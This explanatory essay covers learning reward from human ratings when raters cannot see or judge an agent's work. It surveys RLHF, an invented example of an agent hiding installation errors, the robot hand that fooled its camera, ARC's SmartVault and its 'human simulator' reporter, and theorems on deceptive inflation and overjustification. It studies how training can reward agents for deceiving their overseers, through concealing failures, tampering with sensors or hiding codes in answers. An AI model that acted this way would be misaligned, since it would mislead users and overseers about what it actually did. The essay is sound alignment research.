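# Learning reward from human ratings when raters cannot evaluate what an agent did

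## How reward is learned from ratings, and where rating fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each step, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many goals, nobody knows how to write that rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The rule would have to be written in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that satisfies the rule without doing what the person wanted. In RLHF, people instead look at what the system did and say whether it was good, or which of two attempts was better. By 2023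 this had become the central method for finetuning the leading language models, according to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

Learning reward from human ratings assumes that raters can tell good behaviour from bad when they see it. This is reasonable for a backflip, but much less so for an afternoon's work on a large codebase, where a rater may not see what the agent did, may not understand it, or may not have time to check it. The rater then judges how the work looks, so training rewards the agent for work that looks good, whether or not it is.

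An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment such as a browser, a code repository or a robot's surroundings. Its policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that it uses to choose the next action. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one run, and its return is the total reward for that run. Raters are the people whose judgements serve as training labels.

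### From ratings to a trained policy

Most later work follows the version of RLHF that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. They trained agents to play Atari games and to control simulated robots without giving them access to the score. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts and so produces trajectories, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward.
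2. Software picks pairs of short segments from those trajectories and shows them to a rater as video clips. The rater chooses the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them.
3. Supervised learning adjusts a second network, the reward model, until its scores predict the rater's choices. Those scores are the predicted reward in the first process.

The reward model exists to save human time, since an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and nobody can watch all of it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. Making them took a person less than an hour, while the policy built up about 70 hours of experience. The reward model replaced the rater for the rest of that time. It therefore also applies a rater's mistakes to a great deal of behaviour that no person has seen.

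Raters can also score each run instead of comparing two. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people made them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. For chatbots, raters typically compare two conversations, and the last stage of training usually penalizes the new policy for moving far from the model it started as.

The early tasks suited the method. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds over the average comparison. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of eight robotics tasks. On the Atari game Qbert, agents trained on comparisons that a program generated from the true score eventually did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent trained on human comparisons never beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert confuse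 people. This result comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence, but it is an early sign that what raters can see limits how good a reward model can be.

Agents now do far longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. OpenAI's September report of the same title describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

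### What a comparison reveals

To turn choices into numbers, RLHF needs an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952; researchers also call a rater who follows it "Boltzmann-rational". Write G(A) for the return of run A. Then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(G(A) − G(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two equally good runs give a probability of 0.5. A gap of one point gives 0.73, and a gap of five points gives 0.99. Raters in this model therefore disagree about close calls and almost never about plain ones. (A fuller version multiplies the gap by a constant for how sharply raters discriminate; here it is 1.)

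Fitting the reward model means using the formula in reverse, to infer gaps in return from raters' choices. If raters prefer A to B in a share p of comparisons, the formula implies that A's return minus B's is ln(p / (1 − p)). In practice, training estimates the gaps for all pairs together, by adjusting the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the raters' choices.

Comparisons can recover only the differences in return between runs, since adding ten points to every run would change no choice. This is harmless because the best policy stays the same. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem that unlimited comparisons from raters who see everything and follow the formula determine the returns up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. The condition that matters most here is that raters see everything. A rater who does not must choose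 by the return each run appears to have, and this apparent return replaces G in the formula.

Suppose an agent has to install some software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. Lang and colleagues use a similar example. Three runs are possible. The numbers are invented, with a hidden failure worse than an open one because the user finds out later, after it has done more harm.

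| Run | What happened | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails, and the error message is visible | 0 | 0 |
| B | Fails, and the agent hides the error message | −1 | 2 |
| C | Succeeds | 2 | 2 |

Raters who knew the facts would prefer B to A with probability σ(−1), about 0.27. Raters who see only the screen prefer B with probability σ(2), about 0.88. Fitting a reward model to the screen-only ratings recovers a gap of 2, so the model scores B two points above A when it should score one point below.

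Collecting more labels makes the estimated gap more precise but leaves it wrong by three points. The estimate will usually fall within about 0.6 of 2 with 100 comparisons, and within about 0.06 with 10,000. Taking a majority vote does not help either, since the majority of three independent raters would pick B 96% of the time. High agreement among raters is therefore expected here and is not evidence that they are right.

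Runs B and C look the same, so the reward model gives both a 2. Suppose an agent completes the installation half the time. If it leaves its failures visible, its average score is 1, which matches its true average. If it hides them, it scores 2 on every run while its true average drops to 0.5. Training a policy on these scores therefore pushes it towards hiding failures, even though the reward model has not malfunctioned. The reward model predicts the raters perfectly, which makes it what a later thought experiment calls a human simulator.

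The raters in this example are completely fooled, but real raters may be warier. Suppose they suspect, with probability q, that a clean screen conceals a failure. They then value a clean screen at 2 − 3q, so B still beats A unless q exceeds two thirds. Suspicion that strong also lowers their rating of C, the honest success, by exactly as much as it lowers B's.

### Why raters get it wrong

Casper and colleagues distinguish several obstacles to good ratings. The three that matter most for agents are worth keeping separate because they call for different remedies.

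A rater may not see the relevant facts. The best-known case comes from the same 2017 project as the backflip, in which OpenAI wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object and raters judged it from video. The trained policy placed the hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. The account is an anecdote. It gives no figures for how often the hand did this or how many raters it fooled, and nothing in it suggests that the system had any notion of a rater. It does show that ordinary training can produce behavior that exploits a gap in what raters see, without anyone having planned it. The fix was simple because someone noticed the trick and because the missing fact, depth, was easy to show on screen. This condition is called partial observability, and later work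 developed a formal theory of it.

In other cases the rater can see everything the agent did but cannot judge it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of an attempted mathematical proof, where the rater can read every line and may still lack the competence to say whether it is correct. Showing the rater more would not help, and allowing more time may not either. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

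The third cause is lack of time. The rater could have opened the log file and understood it, but did not. Employers commonly pay raters per example, which often encourages this. The full record of a run that lasts hours may be available but far too long to read, and Casper and colleagues point out that limits on time, attention or care can have the same effect as partial observability. Even so, the remedy is different, because employers can pay for more hours or direct the rater's attention to the part of the record that matters.

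In their survey, Casper and colleagues sort such problems into "tractable" ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and "fundamental" ones, which need some other method. Missing information and careless mistakes are tractable, while raters' inability to judge hard tasks and a policy's ability to mislead people are fundamental. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, and long agent runs make it even less clear. A rater given the complete record of a two-day task no longer lacks information but needs much more time to read it, and may still not understand it after reading it all.

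### Errors of other kinds

Bad labels are not the only way for RLHF to go wrong, and some of the other failures look much the same from outside.

Random noise is the mildest kind of rating error. Raters press the wrong button or lose concentration, and if these slips are unrelated to the content of the runs, they mostly average out. If fully informed raters answered at random a tenth of the time, they would prefer the hidden failure B to the open failure A in 29% of comparisons instead of 27%. A reward model that ignored the slips would still put B below A, but by 0.89 points instead of 1. Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a random answer into their formula to account for such slips, and if the assumed rate is right, this correction restores the full gap. An error that always favors the same kind of run can be corrected this way only if its direction and size are known.

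Tired or hurried raters may click at random, which adds noise, or rely on a shortcut such as trusting a confident tone, which adds bias. Other tired raters are likely to use the same shortcut. Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can correlate across raters in this way, and that people asked to pick text that meets certain constraints, for example, may come to favour evasive answers.

A reward model can also generalise badly from correct labels. When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, from a program that knew the true score rather than from a rater who could be fooled. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had been trained on early, clumsy play and gave poor guidance once the agent played differently. Collecting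 fresh comparisons during training fixes this problem, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. This would not have helped with the robot hand, because raters would still have been judging it through the same camera.

Over-optimisation depends on how strongly the policy is trained to maximise the reward model's score. Any reward model fitted to a limited set of labels scores some behaviour too high and some too low. Training shifts the policy towards behaviour that the reward model overrates, and past some point the score keeps rising while raters would like the results less. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this. It protects less against rater error, because the starting model may already be quite likely to hide an error message.

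One can tell these failures apart by showing the same raters, under the same conditions, runs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters dislike the runs, the reward model has failed to predict their ratings, through bad generalisation or over-optimisation. If the raters approve but a closer inspection finds that the task failed, the ratings are wrong. Raters would dislike the Pong agent's runs, while the robot hand's failure would show up only on closer inspection. That inspection needs a check more reliable than the raters' judgment, such as another camera angle or a test that runs the software. Such a check is easy to get in a simulation, but for much of the work that agents now do, it is difficult or does not exist.

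## A thought experiment: predicting the rater or reporting the truth

When no camera angle or software test can check an agent's work, the AI system may still contain the missing information. A system that plans well has to work out the effects of its actions, including those its raters never see. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked how to train a system to report what it has worked out. Paul Christiano was also first author of the 2017 work on Atari games. Working without experiments, the three proposed ways to train an imaginary AI system to report the truth. For each one, they looked for circumstances in which the system would instead learn to report what raters believe.

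### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. Its sensors and actuators can stop even sophisticated robberies, but only in combinations too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. It chooses its actions in four steps:

1. A predictor, a network trained on video, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. It forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
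2. Raters watch such forecasts and judge whether the outcome looks good.
3. A reward model learns to predict the raters' judgements.
4. A search procedure tries many action sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose forecast the reward model scores highest.

RLHF would train a policy where the vault runs a search, but both select behaviour by the same kind of score.

Raters can follow some plans, such as shutting a door before a thief reaches it. Other plans are so long and intricate that raters can judge them only by the video. Suppose one such plan traps the thief, while another lets the thief leave with the diamond and feeds the camera a picture of an untouched room. Both produce the same video, v. The reward model's score for such plans depends only on the video, so both score f(v). The search therefore does not favor the plan that guards the diamond, and if fooling a camera is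 easier than stopping a skilled thief, it may well find the tampering plan first.

Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is in an unstable position. Sending someone to look inside only adds another sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report.

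### Two reporters that fit the same answers

A predictor that correctly forecasts the results of tampering must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. If a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen rips hours later, the predictor cannot forecast the rip without representing the screen internally. In this sense it "knows" that the video is misleading, a fact that a rater would understand immediately if told. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such facts.

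A natural first method is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Raters cannot answer reliably when plans are intricate, so they provide training answers for easy cases. In these, a weak AI system operates the vault, any tampering it attempts is obvious, and raters label only the cases where they are confident of what happened. The hope is that a reporter trained on easy cases will also answer truthfully in hard ones.

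To test this hope, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the raters each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, each pointing from one variable to another that depends on it. Given the values of some variables, one can infer probabilities for the rest. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A rater's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "out of the country".

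Write z for the predictor's state once it has worked out what will happen, and a for the actions. Two quite different reporters can then answer the easy questions:

- The direct translator computes T(z), where T is a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to the rater's. For the diamond, it goes through the points in space, finds the one that holds the diamond, and gives the matching location.
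- The human simulator takes from z only the forecast video, v(z), and computes H(a, v(z)), the conclusion that a rater would draw from the actions and the video.

The direct translator gives the answer a rater should believe. The human simulator predicts what the rater would believe, so its answer differs from the direct translator's only where the evidence is misleading.

| Plan | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
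|---|---|---|---|
| The vault shuts a door in time | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| A thief visibly covers the camera and takes the diamond | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The vault feeds the camera a false picture by means no rater can follow, and a thief takes the diamond | Gone | Gone | In the vault |

The training set contains plans like the first two and none like the third.

### What a hundred wrong labels do

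Suppose raters label 10,000 easy plans and get every one right. The direct translator and the human simulator both make no errors on these plans, so both fit the labels equally well. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a plain-language account of the problem, says that which one training produces would then depend on inscrutable reasons or a coin flip.

Now suppose the video misled the raters about 100 of the plans. The direct translator gives the true answer for all 100, and training counts these answers as errors, so its error rate is 1%. The human simulator gives the raters' answers, so its error rate is zero. Training that minimises error now favours the human simulator, and more labels of the same quality would not change this.

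This works only if the mistakes are predictable. If the 100 wrong labels were random misclicks, the human simulator could not reproduce them either, and both reporters would have a 1% error rate.

Avoiding every labelling mistake requires a very low error rate. If raters err independently on one plan in 10,000, a set of 10,000 labels has only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. At one in 100,000, the chance is 90%. If the reporter needed a billion examples, the error rate would have to be about one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think even this may be achievable and suggest several ways to make it easier. Training could penalise an answer only when a rater is confident that some alternative is better. An AI critic could point out how the rater might be mistaken, so that doubtful cases are left out of the data. Developers could also find the few labels that most influence how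 the reporter answers confusing questions, and recheck or discard them.

For most of the work they therefore assume perfect labels and look for something else in training that would break the tie. Their candidates are mostly penalties, which training adds to the usual measure of error:

total = average error + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the human simulator incurs a larger penalty than the direct translator, training favors the direct translator, even when the labels contain a few mistakes. With λ at 0.1, a penalty difference of more than 0.1 would outweigh 100 mistakes in 10,000 labels, and a difference of more than 0.001 would outweigh a single mistake.

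Ordinary RLHF lacks the protection of an easy training set, because raters judge whatever runs the agent produces, including misleading ones such as the installation with the hidden error message.

### Better labels and better raters

Christiano and colleagues search for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it fails. A single such world, even an unlikely one, defeats the method, provided that the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question about the world when the model has the information to answer correctly.

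The builder might begin by collecting labels on plans that would fool an observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive colleagues watching the video, then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer considers flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer answers incorrectly, which gives the direct translator an advantage.

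The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter fits the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it fails later, when the vault finds a plan that no human operator could have devised, perhaps one that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that people do not understand.

The builder could then use AI assistants to improve the raters' understanding. Several existing proposals aim at this, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The breaker grants that the assistants are honest and competent, but objects that they may need far more computation than the predictor. Training gives the predictor whatever form forecasts best, while the assistants have to find explanations that a person can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future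 version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might cost much more to train. They want a method that adds little to the cost of training the vault's AI, to remove the economic incentive to build the unsafe version. Within that limit, even well-assisted raters may miss some tampering, and a reporter that simulates them fits every label they give.

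A more speculative proposal skips explanation and has raters adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best. That net might contain no variable for "diamond" or "thief", so raters could use it to predict the video but not to say where the diamond is.

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes one group of entries that proposed to extrapolate from a series of increasingly careful judges. If H(n) stands for the judgements of the nth judge, a model trained on H(1) to H(N) might generalise to the truth, but it might equally generalise to H(M), a judge somewhat better than any in the data who still misses some tampering. Tagging each label with its n would stop the model from settling on a single judge. The model could then learn how labels vary with n up to N, but nothing in the data would determine its output for higher values. *Evaluation-Conditioned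 Training* (2026) proposes a similar method, in which a language model is trained on labels from several levels of oversight and then, in use, is asked for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. The same difficulty applies, since no ideal evaluator supplied any of the labels.

### Penalties and consistency checks

If the labels cannot separate the two reporters, a penalty on complexity might. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The penalty should therefore favour the direct translator, at least when the predictor is small. But the size of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as physical fields, the dictionary has to build up from fields to atoms, molecules, solid objects and finally people before the translator can say how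 many people are present. The dictionary could grow without any obvious limit as predictors grow, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator becomes the simpler reporter.

A penalty on computing time looks stronger. To answer even one question, the human simulator must work through a rater's entire picture of the situation, while the direct translator can look up the answer, reusing inferences that the predictor has already made. To counter this, the breaker needs a world in which human-style inference takes little computation for every question in the training set and the predictor is so large, with perhaps 10 trillion variables, that looking anything up is slow. The builder might respond with harder questions, but neither reporter could answer many of these, such as what an encrypted message says. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample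 less decisive than the earlier ones and leave open that a clever set of questions could give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

A related penalty pushes the reporter to answer using only the early steps of the predictor's computation. The direct translator can stop once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, while the human simulator needs the forecast video, which is computed last. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor's computation may already determine what raters will believe, but not yet whether the theft takes place. A reporter penalized for answering later does best to say "safe" at that point.

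Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many plans. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the diamond looks safe 2% of the time over some range of plans, 1% because the vault stopped the thief and 1% because of tampering. Some of these plans share an innocent-looking feature X, such as repeatedly reading one memory location. The predictor's state reflects that X leads to tampering 49% of the time, but raters see no significance in X and would still put the chance of tampering at 1%.

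With X, the diamond looks safe in about 50% of forecasts. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, and treats the two as independent. The human simulator assigns equal probability to the two explanations whenever the diamond looks safe. It therefore reports tampering in 25% of cases and a successful defence in another 25%, but almost never both, although two unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. Raters could look for this suspicious pattern and penalise it without understanding what X does.

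The breaker responds by proposing a reporter that adjusts its statements to remove the pattern. The reporter would need to find where raters' expectations are wrong, but it might not have to run the huge predictor many times to do so. If the predictor's net is a trillion times the size of a rater's, a net only twice the size of the rater's might reveal many of the same errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from conclusive and think that some consistency check may still work.

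One popular idea in the contest was to reward reporters for being sensitive to what happens in the world, but a reporter can earn this reward without reporting the truth. The reward seems to favour the direct translator when two plans produce identical videos but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. The direct translator gives different answers for the two plans, while the human simulator must give the same answer. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose raters who saw this video would put the chance of theft at 30%. The reporter scrambles the predictor's state into a random number and answers "gone" 30% of the time. Its answers change with the state, and each is plausible given the video, but they are unrelated to where the diamond is.

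Other proposals from the contest met similar replies from the Alignment Research Center:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI system do a task | True answers carry useful information | The reporter hides a code in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon |
| Penalise abrupt changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes slightly | The human simulator reverses its answer once a thief's screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch | A slight change in the state can mean a large change in the world, like adding "not" to a sentence |
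| Penalise reporters that developers could easily adapt to predict people | The human simulator contains a model of people | The reporter contains that model in scrambled form |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Each update to an honest reporter should be small | A stronger predictor may begin to represent the world in a new way, which requires a whole new dictionary |

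The contest drew 197 proposals. The organisers awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. A prize meant that a proposal had survived every counterexample listed so far, which did not show that it worked. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* had offered $50,000 for a proposal that was new to the organisers and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break, but nobody won that amount. Most entries explored approaches that the organisers had already considered. These results are some evidence that the problem is hard, but they reveal little about whether a solution exists, because the contest lasted about two months and was judged by the people who wrote the counterexamples.

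### How far the argument reaches

Nearly all of these counterexamples assume that simulating a rater is simpler or faster than translating the predictor's state, by whatever margin the breaker chooses. If translation were always simpler, an ordinary complexity penalty would be enough to favor it when the labels are perfect. The argument therefore shows that a reporter can answer every easy question correctly and still be a human simulator, but not that training usually produces one. The Alignment Research Center also concedes that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". The point about label errors needs fewer assumptions. Where raters make predictable mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better, though it is still uncertain whether a network will find it and whether the better fit outweighs any extra complexity.

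Christiano and colleagues study the worst case for several reasons. A method that works on systems about as capable as people might fail soon after systems become more capable, particularly if it relies on people outwitting the system, with little warning or time to replace it. Working on paper also lets researchers test many methods in the time it would take to build one, and simple imaginary cases are easier to reason about than real networks. They add that a method that works in every case may be easier to find than one suited to the messy details of practice.

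The drawback of this approach is that it rejects a method for failing in one strange world, even if the method would greatly improve the odds in most others. A developer choosing between methods needs to know how likely each is to fail, and the game does not measure that. If they had too little time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties and reject any plan if even one reporter gives a warning. A reporter that does well on easy questions and then raises an alarm that no rater would have raised is probably not simulating a rater. This safeguard fails if training rewards the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

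In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* later described most of the approaches in the 2021 work as alternatives that the organisation no longer pursues. *Returning to ARC* describes the organisation's current agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect and correct misalignment. Even a direct translator might not solve the whole problem. *Is ELK enough?* describes plausible predictors for which a direct translator would report that the diamond is in the vault regardless of where it actually is.

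Many machine learning researchers expect the problem not to arise, because honest translation may be simpler to learn. Christiano made this case in an earlier post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. The predictor has already modeled the situation, and there may be some simple way to put the result into words. If so, training on good labels should find it. The 2021 work also calls this plausible. The post gives two reasons for doubt. The labels contain predictable mistakes, and a system whose task already involves predicting people has the machinery to simulate a rater but may have to build the machinery for translation from scratch.

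*Advanced intro to AI alignment 2: what values may an AI learn* applies both doubts to a chatbot with a critic, a component that learns to predict the reward raters will give. The chatbot also has a model that forecasts how users will reply, so it represents what users believe as well as what is true. The critic could learn to favour text that matches either the chatbot's beliefs or the user's. The two rules are about equally complex, but the second predicts reward better, because raters sometimes reward falsehoods they don't notice or penalise truths they think are wrong. The post warns that this critic learns from scratch. Current language models instead start from a great deal of human writing, which might favour honest answers. Several groups have since run experiments on how often real networks copy their raters' errors.

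A "human simulator" need not represent its raters or tell them what they would like to hear, though the name suggests that it does. A reporter could work out its answers from the video in much the way a person does. It would then miss hidden tampering for the same reason a person misses it, because it does not use the information in the predictor's state. On this reading, the fault is in how the reporter reasons, and a reporter with no tendency to please anyone would have it too. The remedy would be to train the reporter to use the predictor's state.

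Christiano's earlier post also describes a system that answers well only because good answers earn a low error, and that would answer badly if this changed. When the labels contain predictable mistakes, such a system becomes more like a reporter that predicts its raters. A reporter that reasons just as people do will repeat their mistakes without modeling them, but the more capable a reporter is than its raters, the more it has to predict their mistakes to fit their ratings perfectly.

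## Theorems about raters who see only part of what happened

A reward model that predicts its raters perfectly scores each run by what they think happened in it. Lang and colleagues proved that when the policy that scores highest under such a model is not truly the best one, raters overestimate it more than they would the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. The proofs assume an idealised rater, so their relevance to real training depends on how closely real raters resemble it.

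### The return that training infers

In the model, a run's return G is the sum of the rewards of its states. The rater sees an observation of each state instead of the state itself. If the observations are lines in a log file, a state in which an installation has failed silently might produce no line. O(s) denotes everything the rater sees of run s.

From these observations the rater forms a belief B, which gives a probability to every run that might have occurred. The rater then values the run at its expected return under that belief:

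G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all possible runs s′

Suppose a rater reads a clean log and thinks it 70% likely that the run earned 10 points and 30% likely that it earned none. The apparent return G_obs is then 7, whatever the run actually earned. The rater's belief can be any set of probabilities, so the model covers gullible raters as well as careful ones.

Raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with G_obs in place of G, so unlimited comparisons determine G_obs up to a constant, whereas comparisons by fully informed raters would determine G. Training then maximises J_obs, the policy's average apparent return, instead of J, its average true return. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also maximises J_obs.

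### Overestimates and underestimates

The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent return, or zero if it does not. A policy's overestimation error, E+, and underestimation error, E−, are the averages of these errors over all the runs it produces.

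Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher E+ than the reference and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower E− than the reference and a lower J.

Lowering E− is usually good because it gives raters a more accurate picture. It becomes a failure only when the agent gives up real value to do it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. If the student explains last week's work in 15 minutes, the two of them have time to plan the next steps. If the explanation takes the whole hour, the advisor is better informed but they have no plan.

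The definition of "deceptive" here requires only that raters overestimate the policy more and that its apparent return goes up. A policy can meet both conditions without any internal model of the rater, so the word does not imply intent.

Suppose a right result is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the rater firmly accepts or rejects each. Then E+ is the share of all results that are wrong but accepted, and E− is the share that are right but rejected. Dividing E+ by the share of results that are wrong gives the false positive rate. If training raises the acceptance rate without making more results right, raters must be accepting more wrong results, rejecting fewer right ones, or both.

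### Why a wrong policy must show one of the two failures

The central theorem assumes that the states determine the observations. It compares the policy that training produces, π_obs, with a truly best policy, π*. If π_obs has the highest apparent average but is not truly best, and π* does not have the highest apparent average, then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

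The proof takes three steps:

1. On any run, G_obs − G equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, because at least one of the two is zero. Averaging over runs gives J_obs − J = E+ − E−.
2. Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J. It therefore raises J_obs − J, and with it E+ − E−.
3. That can happen only if E+ rises or E− falls. A rise in E+, together with the higher J_obs, is deceptive inflation. A fall in E−, together with the lower J, is overjustification.

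*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the error in the policy's favour grows by at least as much as its true return falls. In the invented installation task from earlier, hiding failures lowered the policy's true return by 0.5 points and increased the error in its favour by 1.5.

Steps 2 and 3 work for any two policies, optimal or not, where one looks better than the other but is worse. A researcher who does not know the best policy can therefore use the model before training as the reference, and check whether training raised its apparent performance while its true performance fell.

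The theorem, however, only sorts the ways training can go wrong into two kinds. Estimating how often or how badly training goes wrong requires specifying particular payoffs and beliefs.

### When hiding errors pays

In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, a package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. The agent loses 5 points for a failed attempt, and if it has suppressed the error messages, it loses a further r points because the rater dislikes concealment.

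The rater reads the log. A successful installation always appears in the log. If the agent hides a failure, the log shows only the drivers, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them. The return is 1 if the agent stopped and −4 − r if it hid a failure. If a rater who sees such a log assigns probability h to a hidden failure, the apparent return is 1 − h(5 + r).

An open failure has a return of −4, and the rater knows it. Hiding errors therefore pays whenever the ambiguous log looks better than −4, which is the case when

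h < 5 / (5 + r)

When r = 1, training stops favouring the trick only if raters are more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure. When r = 20, meaning that raters dislike concealment much more, the threshold falls to 20%. It does not depend on the chance that the installation succeeds.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, r is 1, and raters suspect a hidden failure with probability one half.

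| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average | Apparent average | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Installs CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Training selects the third policy, although the second is actually the best. This is deceptive inflation, because the overestimation error and the apparent average have both increased. Lang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated raters with different levels of suspicion and dislike of concealment, and the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

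### When suspicion does the harm

Making raters more suspicious works in the case above, but not when the installation is unlikely to succeed. With a 10% chance of success, an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, so the agent should stop and keep its 1 point. Raters who are 90% sure that a log with only the drivers conceals a failure would value stopping at −4.4. An open attempt looks better to them, so training leads to overjustification, in this case an agent that makes a nearly hopeless attempt because stopping would look like a cover-up.

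Less suspicion does not fix this. At 50%, stopping has an apparent average of −2, while an attempt with hidden errors has −0.7. Stopping does not score highest at any level of suspicion, because an attempt with hidden errors produces the same log as stopping when the attempt fails and a much better one when it succeeds.

In the second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails. A "verbose" option also logs a success, but among output that the rater would prefer not to read, which subtracts r points. After Python is installed, successfully installing NumPy adds 5 points and failing subtracts 1. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the rater assigns probability t to the agent having installed it without the verbose option, and 1 − t to the agent never having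 tried. Here the installation has a 50% chance of success and r = 1.

| What the agent does after installing Python | True average | Apparent average, t = 0.9 | Apparent average, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Distrustful raters push the agent towards verbose output, which earns half a point less true reward on average than the quiet installation. Trusting raters push it towards doing nothing, because they give it credit for NumPy anyway and doing nothing avoids the risk of a visible failure. With these payoffs, the switch comes at t = 0.3. The quiet installation is truly the best policy, but it doesn't score highest at any level of trust. Simulated training agreed with the predicted threshold in all but four of the settings that Lang and colleagues tried.

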